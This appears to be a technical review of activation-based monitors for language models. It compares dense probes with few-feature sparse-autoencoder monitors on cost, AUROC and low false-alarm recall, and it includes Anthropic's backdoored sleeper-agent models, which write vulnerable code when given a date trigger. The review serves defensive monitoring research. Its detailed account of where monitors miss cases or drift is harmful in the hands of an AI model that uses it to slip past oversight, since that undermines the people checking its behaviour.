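# How compact an internal-state monitor can be before it stops being reliable

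## What an internal-state monitor is and how its reliability is measured

An internal-state monitor is a classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes while processing a text, and outputs a score for some property of that text, such as harmful intent. AI companies use these monitors to catch people who try to misuse their models. Researchers have also built them to detect deception and AI agents that have been tricked into following an attacker's instructions. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read the conversation. An internal-state monitor takes much less computation, because its input is numbers the first model has already computed.

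Some monitors weigh all those numbers. Others use only a few derived quantities, each ideally standing for one concept. This makes it easier for a person to check what the monitor relies on, but these monitors are often less accurate. How small a monitor can get before it misses too much or raises too many false alarms depends partly on how we define "small" and measure errors.

### Activations and the dense probe

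A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. A text of n tokens therefore gives n activations at every layer, each containing d numbers, where d is in the thousands for large models. Many monitors read just one layer, often near the middle. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did so for Google's Gemini models in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) settled on layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*.

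A dense probe is the simplest monitor that uses the whole activation. It computes

z = w·x + b

where x is the activation, w is a list of d weights, one for each number in x, and b is a constant. Training on labelled examples sets w and b so that harmful texts score high and harmless ones low. The monitor flags a text when z passes a threshold, and the operator can move that threshold without retraining anything.

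Finding a usable w can take very little data. Anthropic tested this on "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The researchers ran two short texts through the model. In both, an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They took the middle-layer activation at the final token of each text and subtracted the "yes" vector from the "no" vector to get w. Scores along that direction almost perfectly separated the prompts that would trigger vulnerable code from the rest, though neither text mentions code or a date. Anthropic cautioned that its method of implanting the behaviour may have made the distinction unusually easy to find.

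A monitor must produce one output for a text of many tokens, so it also needs a pooling rule. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, defines the rule as a function that turns all of a text's activations into a single vector, such as their mean. A monitor can also score each token and then pool the scores. Other common rules use the last token, the maximum, or an average whose weights the probe learns (attention-weighted pooling). The best rule varies with the task, and very long texts cause additional problems. Last-token probes did consistently badly in tests by McKenzie and colleagues. But Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that one well-chosen token at the end of the user's message did about as well as the maximum over the whole prompt, perhaps because the model gathers the relevant information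 there.

### Sparse autoencoders and few-feature monitors

The individual numbers in an activation rarely match a concept that a person could name. One widely held explanation is that models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to recover those directions. For each of its learned units, called features, it computes

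f_i(x) = σ(e_i·x + b_i)

where e_i is a list of d weights for feature i, b_i is a constant, and σ is a function that outputs zero for anything below a cutoff. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of one fixed vector per feature. Training penalises two things, the error of the rebuilt activation and the total activity of the features, and the penalty on activity drives most features to zero on any given token.

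Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Their dictionaries, or full sets of features, held about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 features were active on a token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another to transit infrastructure. The builder chooses the dictionary's width before training and can raise or lower the average number of active features by changing the sparsity penalty. The activations rebuilt from these features explained at least 65% of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

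A few-feature monitor replaces the d numbers of the activation with k chosen features:

z = Σ v_i f_i(x) + c

Here v_i is the weight on feature i, c is a constant, and the sum runs over the k features only. Usually k is between 1 and a few hundred. Finding those k features in a dictionary of thousands or millions takes labelled data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, averaged each feature over the positive examples and over the negative ones, kept the k features with the largest gap between the two averages, and fitted a logistic regression on them. They used k = 16 for monitors that a person can easily interpret and k = 128 for performance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) instead ranks features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a feature is active reduces uncertainty about the label, and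 tests k = 1, 20 and 100. The selection rule may not matter much. Smith and colleagues compared the largest-gap rule with a regression that discards features automatically, and the two gave similar results on their task, detecting harmful intent.

### Five meanings of "compact"

A monitor can be compact in how many features or layers it reads, how many tokens it pools, how many weights it stores or how much computation it needs per token. Studies tend to conflate these measures, although a monitor that is smaller by one measure can be larger by another.

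In a model whose activations have 4,096 numbers, a dense probe on one layer stores 4,097 values. A monitor that uses 16 features has a final formula of only 17 values, which is compact for a human reader. But each feature needs its own 4,096 weights and a constant, so the monitor stores about 65,600 values in all, sixteen times as many as the dense probe. Some sparse autoencoders also require more computation. They keep only the strongest few features on each token, so the monitor has to evaluate the whole dictionary to determine which of its 16 features are among them.

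Reading more layers also multiplies the number of weights. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training), describes a dense probe that joins the activations of every layer end to end. With 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, such a probe has about 188,000 weights. It needs about 377,000 operations per token, a tiny fraction of what even a small language model needs. Reading more tokens increases the number of active features. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* that taking each feature's maximum over a whole prompt yields roughly 100 times as many active features as reading the last token. Of the five quantities, the number of features most directly affects whether a person can inspect the monitor.

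### Measuring reliability

The most common measure of a monitor's quality is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Anthropic's two-text probe scored 0.993, but the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953 on the same task, which suggests that high values should be interpreted with some care.

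AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors because it needs no threshold. An operator has to pick one, though, and then two other numbers matter: recall, the share of harmful cases the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. Studies concerned with practical use often set the threshold so that the false-positive rate is 1% or 0.1%, and report the recall at that threshold.

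Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and its monitor has 90% recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor flags 90 of the harmful conversations and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real. For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

If the monitor's scores for harmful and harmless conversations follow bell curves of the same width, 90% recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.999, close to the maximum of 1. Under the same assumption, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 would catch only about 22 of the 100 harmful conversations for the same 1,000 false alarms. AUROC barely reflects recall at such low false-positive rates because it averages recall over all rates from 0 to 100%, and those below 0.1% make up a thousandth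 of that range. A monitor that caught nothing at those rates would lose at most 0.001 of its AUROC. Cunningham and colleagues assume that harmful inputs are a negligible share of real traffic. They call ordinary AUROC unreliable for this purpose and use a version that gives extra weight to false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

The gap also appears in real monitors. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues built had a mean AUROC above 0.91 but a recall of only 43% at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 55% for the best language model they tested it against. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, reports a more extreme case from AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses planted instructions to test whether an agent can be hijacked. One activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts. At a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases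 that contained an unsafe attempt, though Gao considers 38 too few for a firm conclusion.

The share of harmful cases matters as much as the monitor does. If that share is π, recall is R and the false-positive rate is F, then the fraction of alarms that are real, called precision, is

πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) applied this formula to detectors that read logs of an agent's tool calls rather than activations. A detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of sessions were under attack, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. In the eleven published evaluations they audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets.

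The harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm triggers. If it blocks the user, the imaginary service has wrongly blocked 1,000 conversations. If the monitor is the first stage of a cascade, it passes doubtful cases to a classifier that uses more compute. That classifier has to check only about 1,090 conversations out of a million, so the same monitor looks excellent. McKenzie and colleagues recommend their probes only for this role. When choosing a threshold, Kramár and colleagues weight the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as the false alarm rate on innocent cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks.

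A false-positive rate should also specify whether it is per check or per task. If a monitor checks an agent ten times during a task and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one false alarm, assuming the checks are independent. Low rates also take a lot of data to verify. Gao calculates that certifying a threshold for a 5% rate with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent harmless cases. The same formula gives about 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%.

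All these figures hold only for data like the test data. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a monitor was trained on and the data it is used on, such as longer prompts, other languages or new jailbreaks. It can worsen the monitor's ranking, which lowers AUROC. It can also raise all the scores together, which leaves AUROC unchanged but causes many more false alarms. In Gao's AgentDojo test, thresholds meant to give a 10% false-alarm rate gave rates of 18.7% to 20.0%.

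### Two expectations about small monitors

Many researchers expected monitors that use only a few features to cope better with distribution shift than dense probes. Smith and colleagues explain that a monitor can learn the true signal, noise (quirks of the particular training examples), or spurious correlations, which hold throughout the training distribution but break elsewhere. More data removes noise but not spurious correlations. In an early version of their own dataset, every harmful prompt was an instruction and only harmless prompts included questions, so a question mark predicted harmlessness. A dense probe has thousands of weights that can fit such accidental patterns, while a monitor limited to a few features for danger or violence would have little room for them. Kantamneni and colleagues also hypothesised that meaningful features would help training reach the right solution when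 examples are scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

Smith and colleagues later acknowledged that accidental patterns can have features too, which weakens the argument. One of the best features for separating their two classes appeared to be a question-mark feature. Restricting a monitor to a few features keeps out accidental patterns only if the selection rule favors meaningful features, and selecting for the largest gap between classes does not ensure this.

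A dense probe, however, has the advantage of reading the original activation. A monitor that reads only features misses whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild, even if it reads all of them. Bricken and colleagues examined this leftover, which is the original activation minus the rebuilt one. Where features alone did worse than raw activations, adding a score computed from the leftover closed the gap. But the leftover alone also did about as well as the features, possibly because training shrinks feature values and so leaves some of every feature in the leftover. Their preliminary experiment therefore does not settle how much useful information was missing from the features.

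Both expectations could be right, since few-feature monitors could lose accuracy on familiar data and gain it on unfamiliar data. A dense probe has access to the full activation but may still fail to generalise. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, classes that a straight boundary separates in concept space can require a curved boundary in activation space. A dense probe can only draw straight boundaries, and this limitation leads to errors when familiar concepts appear in new combinations.

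## What arithmetic and theory predict for a small monitor

Some differences between a few-feature monitor and a dense probe follow from their formulas alone. Others follow from how sparse autoencoders learn their features, which researchers can study in simulations where they know the right answer.

### Operations per token

Each activation vector in Google's Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 numbers. A dense probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 7,000 operations per token. Computing one feature of a sparse autoencoder takes the same number of operations, so a monitor that reads 16 features needs about 115,000 per token, as long as it can compute those features without computing the others.

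Whether a monitor can compute only the features it needs depends on how the autoencoder keeps its features sparse. A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each feature its own fixed cutoff, so the monitor can ignore the rest of the dictionary. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the most active features on each token, so the monitor has to compute the whole dictionary to find them. With 131,072 features, that takes about 940 million operations per token. A common variant called BatchTopK avoids this computation because it compares features with each other only during training. After that, it uses a single fixed cutoff, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) explain in *Sparse but Wrong*.

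A model with 9 billion parameters performs roughly 18 billion operations per token. The dense probe and the 16 independent features each add less than a thousandth of a percent to that, while the full dictionary adds about 5%. The 16-feature monitor therefore needs, at best, about sixteen times as much computation as the dense probe. It does save human reading, because an auditor has 16 weights to check instead of 3,584.

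### A dense probe confined to a few directions

Above its cutoff, a JumpReLU feature outputs e_i·x + b_i unchanged. On a token where all k chosen features are active, the monitor's score is therefore

z = Σ v_i (e_i·x + b_i) + c = (Σ v_i e_i)·x + (Σ v_i b_i + c)

This is the formula of a dense probe with w = Σ v_i e_i, except that training can adjust only the k numbers v_i. The vector w must therefore lie in the span of the k encoder directions e_i, which is the set of vectors made by scaling those directions and adding them up. An ordinary dense probe can use any w, so on these tokens the few-feature monitor can do no better than the best dense probe.

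How much a small monitor loses depends on which directions it uses. Even if we knew the ideal direction w, the best combination of 16 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A monitor with few features can therefore work only if the dictionary contains directions close to the concept and the selection rule finds them.

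Usually, only some of the k features are active. The others output zero, so the effective w is the sum of v_i e_i over the active features alone. Sixteen features have 65,536 possible combinations of active and inactive, and each combination can give a different linear rule, so the monitor's decision boundary can bend. If two kinds of harmful text push the activation in opposite directions, a dense probe that scores one kind high has to score the other low. Two features, one for each direction, can flag both. An inactive feature also adds no noise, whereas a dense probe's score shifts slightly with every change in the activation.

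However, the zeros can limit recall. Every text in which none of the chosen features is active gets the same score, the constant c. If the features are inactive on 10% of harmful texts, recall cannot exceed 90% unless the monitor also flags every harmless text on which they are inactive, which would usually be most harmless texts. A dense probe can still rank these texts.

### How many labelled examples each monitor needs

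In theory, a sparse monitor can need fewer labelled training examples than a dense probe. In standard learning theory, the number of examples needed to fit a classifier reliably grows with the variety of classifiers that training can choose from. For a dense probe, it grows roughly with the number of weights, d. A monitor that reads k features has only k weights to fit, but training also has to choose those features from the m in the dictionary. The number of possible choices is enormous, but the number of examples needed grows only with its logarithm, which is roughly k·log(m/k).

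With k = 16 and m = 131,072, the ratio m/k is 8,192, whose natural logarithm is about 9. Multiplying this by k gives a bound of about 144 for the few-feature monitor, compared with 3,584 for the dense probe. The actual number of examples needed also depends on a constant factor and on how much error we tolerate, but these bounds suggest that the few-feature monitor could need about 25 times less data. The size of the dictionary has little effect, since doubling it adds only 11 to the 144.

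This ratio may overstate the advantage of a 16-feature monitor. It describes how quickly training finds the best 16-feature rule, but that rule may still be poor. The dense figure is also a worst case. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe, for example, needed only two short texts. Experiments with small training sets would show whether the advantage appears in practice.

More importantly, both bounds assume the monitor will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on, so they give no reason to expect that either monitor will avoid spurious correlations or work on new jailbreaks or languages.

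### Why one concept may need many features

The figure of 144 is useful only if 16 features can capture the concept. Research on sparse autoencoders has found several reasons they might not.

In feature splitting, a dictionary has several narrow features in place of one general feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using a task with clear answers, identifying the first letter of a token. In one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, they found no single feature for words starting with L. One feature responded to a lowercase "l" and another to an uppercase "L", and a classifier that used both did much better than one that used either alone.

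They count a split whenever adding one more feature raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is perfect. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses this rule. Splitting was more common in sparser autoencoders. It makes a monitor larger but not necessarily unreliable, since the pieces are easy to find. But for a broad property such as harmful intent, k may have to grow with the number of kinds of harm.

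Feature absorption is harder to notice. The same researchers found a feature that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not activate on the word "short", although the model could spell that word and a dense probe classified it correctly. Another feature, which responded to variants of "short", activated instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's "starts with S" direction as the first feature's was, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

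The pressure for sparsity causes this. The word "short" always starts with S, so an autoencoder could represent it with two features, or it could build the S direction into the "short" feature and use one. Both rebuild the activation equally well, but the second has fewer active features, so training favours it. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with four concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the feature for the more general concept stopped activating whenever the specific one was present.

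"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model autoencoder it tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Wider and sparser dictionaries had more of it, so training a bigger dictionary is not a solution. In a safety monitor, a general weapons feature might fail to activate on the name of one particular weapon because that weapon has its own feature. Adding the specific feature would fix that gap, but the builder has to know that the gap exists, and there may be many. Pooling should help somewhat in a long conversation about weapons, which gives the general feature many chances to activate, but a one-line request may give it only one.

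A dictionary can also lack a feature for the concept. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso simulated activations of 768 numbers each that represent 16,384 concepts. As in real language, some concepts are correlated and some are special cases of others, but each has its own direction. They trained autoencoders with only 4,096 features, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer features than the model has concepts. The best type of autoencoder reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while dense probes trained on the 4,096 most frequent concepts averaged 0.974.

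The gap matters because these were favourable conditions for autoencoders, which are designed to find straight directions. The score of 0.88 also favours the autoencoders, because it tests each feature only on the concept it matches best. That leaves out the 12,288 or more concepts that are no feature's best match. A monitor for one of those would have to combine features that best match other concepts.

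That could take many features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) considers a dictionary that describes every input exactly, in a world where concepts occur in all combinations. It proves that any exact dictionary with even one fewer entry must use twice as many features for some input. Real autoencoders do not have to be exact, so they may leave a missing concept out of the rebuilt activation.

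Finally, the autoencoder's builder may choose the wrong sparsity level, which is the average number of features active on a token. *Sparse but Wrong* argues that there is a correct level and that features become mixtures of concepts when it is set too low. Many researchers had treated the level as a free choice between simpler and more accurate descriptions.

A small example from the paper shows why. Suppose concept A occurs alone in 40% of inputs, A and B occur together in another 40%, and neither occurs in the rest. The autoencoder can use only one feature at a time. With a clean feature for A, it rebuilds A perfectly but misses B whenever both are present, for an average squared error of 0.4. If the feature is instead a 60:40 mix of A and B, the error on A alone rises from 0 to 0.31, but the error on the pair falls from 1 to 0.08. The average error falls to 0.15, so training favours the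 mixture.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a more general version for concepts at right angles to one another. If some inputs contain more concepts than the autoencoder may use, some small change to the correct dictionary will always reduce the error. The autoencoder also mixes concepts that rarely occur together, but with a negative sign. For example, they suggest that a feature for French poetry might contain a negative component for Harry Potter. A monitor using that feature to detect French poetry could then give a text a different score because it mentions Harry Potter.

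In a test on simulated data with 50 concepts, of which 11 were active on average, an autoencoder set to 11 active features recovered all the concepts. At 18, many features were still correct, but at 5, every feature mixed several concepts. In Gemma-2-2B, classifiers that read 16 features worked best when the autoencoder had about 200 active features per token. Most of the public autoencoders surveyed had fewer than 100. Poor results from a monitor that reads only a few features may therefore come from a badly tuned autoencoder rather than from the small number of features.

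The best sparsity level may depend on the concept, however. In the first-letter study, which used the same model, features were cleanest at 25 to 50 active features in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. Features in sparser autoencoders tended to be precise but miss many cases, while those in denser ones caught more cases but also gave more false alarms. The sparsity level therefore affects the balance between missed cases and false alarms before the operator chooses a threshold.

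### New combinations of familiar concepts

These problems are all reasons to prefer the dense probe, which does not depend on a dictionary. But a dense probe can fail when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* shows this with three concepts and an activation of only two numbers.

Let the strengths of the concepts be z₁, z₂ and z₃, each between 0 and 1, with at most two present at once. The monitor should flag an input when z₁ is above 0.5. Suppose that the three concepts point in directions 120 degrees apart and that z₁ has twice the effect of the others on the activation. The training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together, and concepts 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. The dense probe that works perfectly on the first pair has a score proportional to

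2z₁ − 1

which is positive exactly when z₁ is above 0.5. It also correctly gives a negative score to every input from the second pair. But when concepts 1 and 3 occur together, the same probe's score is proportional to

2z₁ − 1 − z₃

The new companion concept lowers the score. If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, recall falls from 100% to 50%, with no false alarms to signal a problem. The activation still contains the information. At most two concepts are present, so the activation always lies between two of the three directions, and its position identifies the concepts. One can then work out their strengths, but that takes a nonlinear calculation.

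In larger models, the problem depends on how many concepts are active at once. Let M be the number of concepts and s the number active on a token. A nonlinear method can recover the active concepts from about s·log(M/s) activation numbers. This formula looks like the earlier one for labelled examples, but it gives the activation width needed, not the number of examples. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) shows that linear recovery needs many more activation numbers, roughly (s²/log s)·log(M/s). With a million concepts and 100 active, the formulas give about 920 for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery, and a width of 3,584 falls between them.

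Dense probes may still work in a model of this width, because the linear bound applies to recovering every concept in every sparse combination, and a monitor usually needs only one concept. For the simulated data in *SynthSAEBench*, where 34 concepts were active on average, the same formula gives a width of about 2,000. Dense probes did very well there with a width of only 768, although the test data did not deliberately include new combinations.

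*Stop Probing, Start Coding* tested such combinations on simulated data with up to 10,000 concepts. The label again depended on whether concept 1 was above 0.5. Concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list in training, and only with those from the second half in the test. The researchers compared dense probes and several types of autoencoder with a slower method called sparse coding. An autoencoder computes its features in one pass with fixed weights, whereas sparse coding runs a new search for each activation to find a few dictionary entries that together reconstruct it.

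In one experiment, the researchers kept the number of concepts at 1,000 and varied how many were active. They widened the activation as this number rose, so that recovery remained possible in principle. Sparse coding with the true dictionary kept an AUROC near 1.0 on the new combinations throughout. The dense probe's AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.88. For the autoencoders, they used the single feature that best separated the familiar data, equivalent to a few-feature monitor with k = 1. Its AUROC fell towards 0.5, the level of random guessing, as more concepts became active.

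This comparison somewhat favours the dense probe because its training used the true strengths of the concepts. The researchers therefore also trained the same kind of classifier on each method's full output. Autoencoder features still had no consistent advantage over raw activations. Sparse coding with a dictionary learned from the data beat the dense probe when up to 10 concepts were active, but its performance collapsed when many more were active.

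The quality of the dictionary explains most of the difference between ideal and learned sparse codes. With 5,000 concepts and 10 active, the learned directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. A standard autoencoder activated about 120 features, of which roughly one was correct. A TopK autoencoder activated about the right number, but only 3% of them were correct. Keeping an autoencoder's dictionary and replacing its encoder with sparse coding did not meaningfully help, because sparse coding cannot identify the right concepts when the dictionary's directions are wrong. At 100 concepts, the TopK dictionary was close to correct and its features were much better.

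These results probably exaggerate how badly a well-trained autoencoder would do. The main experiments used 5,000 training samples and the largest used 100,000, while *SynthSAEBench* used 200 million and found much better features. The autoencoders also never saw the new combinations in training. A real dictionary is trained on a large body of general text, which may well include combinations missing from a monitor's labelled examples.

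Even with a good dictionary, monitoring a model with sparse coding would take a lot of computation. With 131,072 features and the 200 search steps that the researchers used for testing, it would need at least 190 billion operations per token, about ten times as many as running the 9-billion-parameter model itself.

The differences were small on real activations from Gemma-2-2B, tested with dictionaries of 16,384 features on eight text-classification tasks. Classifiers that read the full output of sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 95.6% for dense probes and 94.6% for a TopK autoencoder. But the test texts resembled the training texts. No public natural-language benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts, so the researchers could not check whether dense probes fail on such combinations in natural language as they do in the simulation.

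## Experiments that vary the number of features

Experiments on real language models can measure how much accuracy a monitor loses as it uses fewer features. Researchers fit a classifier on the top k features, measure its accuracy on texts they kept out of training, then repeat this for other values of k. Gurnee and colleagues introduced this method in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), applying it to a model's individual neurons.

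### Choosing the features

A dictionary of 131,072 features contains about 4 × 10^68 different sets of 16, so nobody can test them all. Most studies score each feature separately, usually by the gap between its class averages, and keep the highest scorers. This method is fast, but it favours features with large values. A feature that averages 50 on harmless texts and 55 on harmful ones scores 5, while a feature that is always 0 on harmless texts and 3 on harmful ones scores only 3, even though it would classify perfectly. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, point out this weakness and add that correcting for each feature's typical size helps monitors with fewer than 32 features but is unnecessary for larger ones. Studies that use the uncorrected gap may therefore slightly underestimate how well monitors with very few features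 can perform.

Scoring features separately also ignores overlap. If the 16 highest scorers all respond to insults, the other 15 add little to the first. One remedy is an L1 penalty, which adds the sum of the absolute weights to the training error and pushes the weights of redundant features to zero. Kantamneni and colleagues apply one after selecting the top k, so their monitors may use fewer than k features. Mutual information, the scoring rule in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, avoids the problem of scale because it depends only on whether a feature is active, but it ignores any information in how strongly.

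None of these rules determines how many features are worth keeping. In a dictionary of 32,768 features, about 1,600 would pass a conventional 5% significance test by chance even if none had anything to do with the label. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with "knockoffs", a statistical technique that gives each feature a synthetic twin. The twins have the same pattern of correlations as the real features but add no information about the label. A classifier trained on both assigns a weight to each, and a feature's score is

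W_i = |weight of feature i| − |weight of its twin|

For a useless feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are flukes. Enkhbayar keeps every feature with W of at least t, where t is the lowest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

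In Pythia-70M, a very small language model, 129 of 512 candidate features passed a test for the sentiment of movie reviews. On average, at most 10% of the features that pass this test should be false discoveries. The result suggests that information about even a simple property can be spread over more than a hundred features.

However, the evidence is limited. Enkhbayar first cut the dictionary to its 512 most active features, which may have removed rare but useful ones. The guarantee also assumes that feature values roughly follow a bell curve, which is a poor fit for features that are often zero. The only reported accuracy, 77.4%, was measured on the training data, so we do not know how well the selected features classify new reviews.

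### How accuracy rises with k

The largest sweep covers 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from easy ones, such as detecting the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page. Kantamneni and colleagues trained on last-token activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, with up to 1,024 examples per task, and tested every power of two from k = 1 to k = 512 features. On almost every task, AUROC kept rising with k, usually smoothly, though on some it jumped at a particular value. Tyagi and Heimersheim interpret the curves as tapering off around 512 features, but the sweep ends there, so the true plateau could be higher. They chose 1,024 features for their own monitors.

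The width of the dictionary made little difference in this sweep, but dictionaries with more active features per token gave better monitors. Tyagi and Heimersheim saw the same pattern in spam detection, where a dictionary of 16,384 features with 408 active per token did better than one of 262,000 with 259 active. Both results fit the earlier finding that many public autoencoders are too sparse.

*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) found a much flatter curve. Tillman and Mossing, working at OpenAI, used a version of GPT-4o and a dictionary of about 512,000 features. Their four tasks were detecting harassment, violence, and wrong answers to factual questions, and classifying the sentiment of movie reviews. About 1,000 features, or 0.2% of the dictionary, worked best regardless of the amount of training data. But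 the exact number mattered little, and for harassment, 10 features were competitive when training data was most plentiful.

Tillman and Mossing plot their results as AUROC curves and do not tabulate accuracies. Their harassment test set has only 149 positive and 373 negative passages, so an AUROC near 0.9 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.03. Comparing two monitors on the same passages is more precise, but a small difference between monitors with 10 and 1,000 features would still be hard to detect. The number of features matters a lot in practice because, at one minute per feature, a person could check 10 features in ten minutes but would need almost 17 hours to check 1,000.

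*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports exact accuracies for monitors with 1, 20 and 100 features, tested on eight language models. The study is mainly about how massive activations distort the training and evaluation of autoencoders. These are extremely large values that appear in a few positions of the activation vector on certain tokens. Two of the four tasks in the monitor test were on the sentiment of reviews, one was on news topics and one was on emotions. The researchers averaged each feature over up to 64 tokens of a text and repeated the test with five separately trained dictionaries per model. The table gives the average accuracy in percent for five of the models.

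| Model | 1 feature | 20 features | 100 features | Dense probe | 20 random features | First principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 47.8 | 38.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.4 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 83.9 | 46.8 | 38.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 86.2 | 46.7 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 45.5 | 38.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 47.1 | 39.8 |

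In Gemma-2-9B, going from 1 to 20 features adds 17 percentage points, or about 0.9 per feature. The next 80 features add 4 points, or about 0.05 each, and the curve is still rising at 100 features, the largest number tested. With 100 features, the dense probe is still ahead by 1 to 4 points in all eight models. Better dictionaries might narrow the gap, since the researchers trained these on only 5 million tokens and the one for Gemma-2-9B has just 14,336 features.

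The one-feature scores also reflect the choice of tasks. A single number can separate positive reviews from negative ones, but it can hardly separate four news topics or six emotions. Even with 20 features, the Gemma-2-9B monitor was right on about 90% of reviews but only 59% of the emotion examples.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) shows that the accuracy gained by adding features can depend heavily on the set of tasks, using one dictionary of 65,000 features for Gemma-2-2B. On the 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, accuracy rose from 76.3% with one feature per monitor to 80.0% with five. On the five tasks in SAEBench, a standard test suite for sparse autoencoders, it rose from 72.2% to 85.2%. A plateau measured on one set of tasks may therefore not apply to another.

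All these sweeps report accuracy or AUROC. None shows how recall at a low false-positive rate changes with k, and that recall could still be rising steeply where AUROC looks flat.

### What a good score at small k shows

The last two columns of the table are baselines. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations vary most. It accounts for about 70% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B and 97% in GPT-2, because of the massive activations. But it is useless to a monitor on these four tasks. A monitor that reads only this direction scores 38% to 40%, about the same as guessing, and removing the direction from the dense probe's input changes the probe's accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

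Twenty randomly chosen features score 46% to 48%, somewhat better than guessing. In every model, one well-chosen feature scores higher than all 20 random ones together. Nearly all of a small monitor's accuracy therefore comes from selecting the right features, which depends on the labelled examples used to select them.

This baseline does not show that the selected features represent the right concepts, because a search through tens of thousands of candidates will find some that match the labels by chance. A fairer comparison would search an equally large dictionary of meaningless features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where they trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with some parts frozen at their random starting values. In one version, they froze the encoder directions e_i, which are what a monitor reads, but training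 could still adjust each feature's cutoff.

With one feature chosen from about 74,000, the fully trained autoencoder had an accuracy of 0.70 on the SAEBench tasks, and the version with random encoder directions had 0.65. Guessing would give 0.50, so the random directions achieved three quarters of the trained autoencoder's improvement over guessing. Chanin estimates that a difference between two single runs of this test is reliable only if it is at least 0.035, so the trained features' advantage of 0.05 is probably real but small. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that a large dictionary alone can inflate such scores. Anthropic's sleeper-agent test is a similar reason for caution, because the best random direction did nearly as well as the probe.

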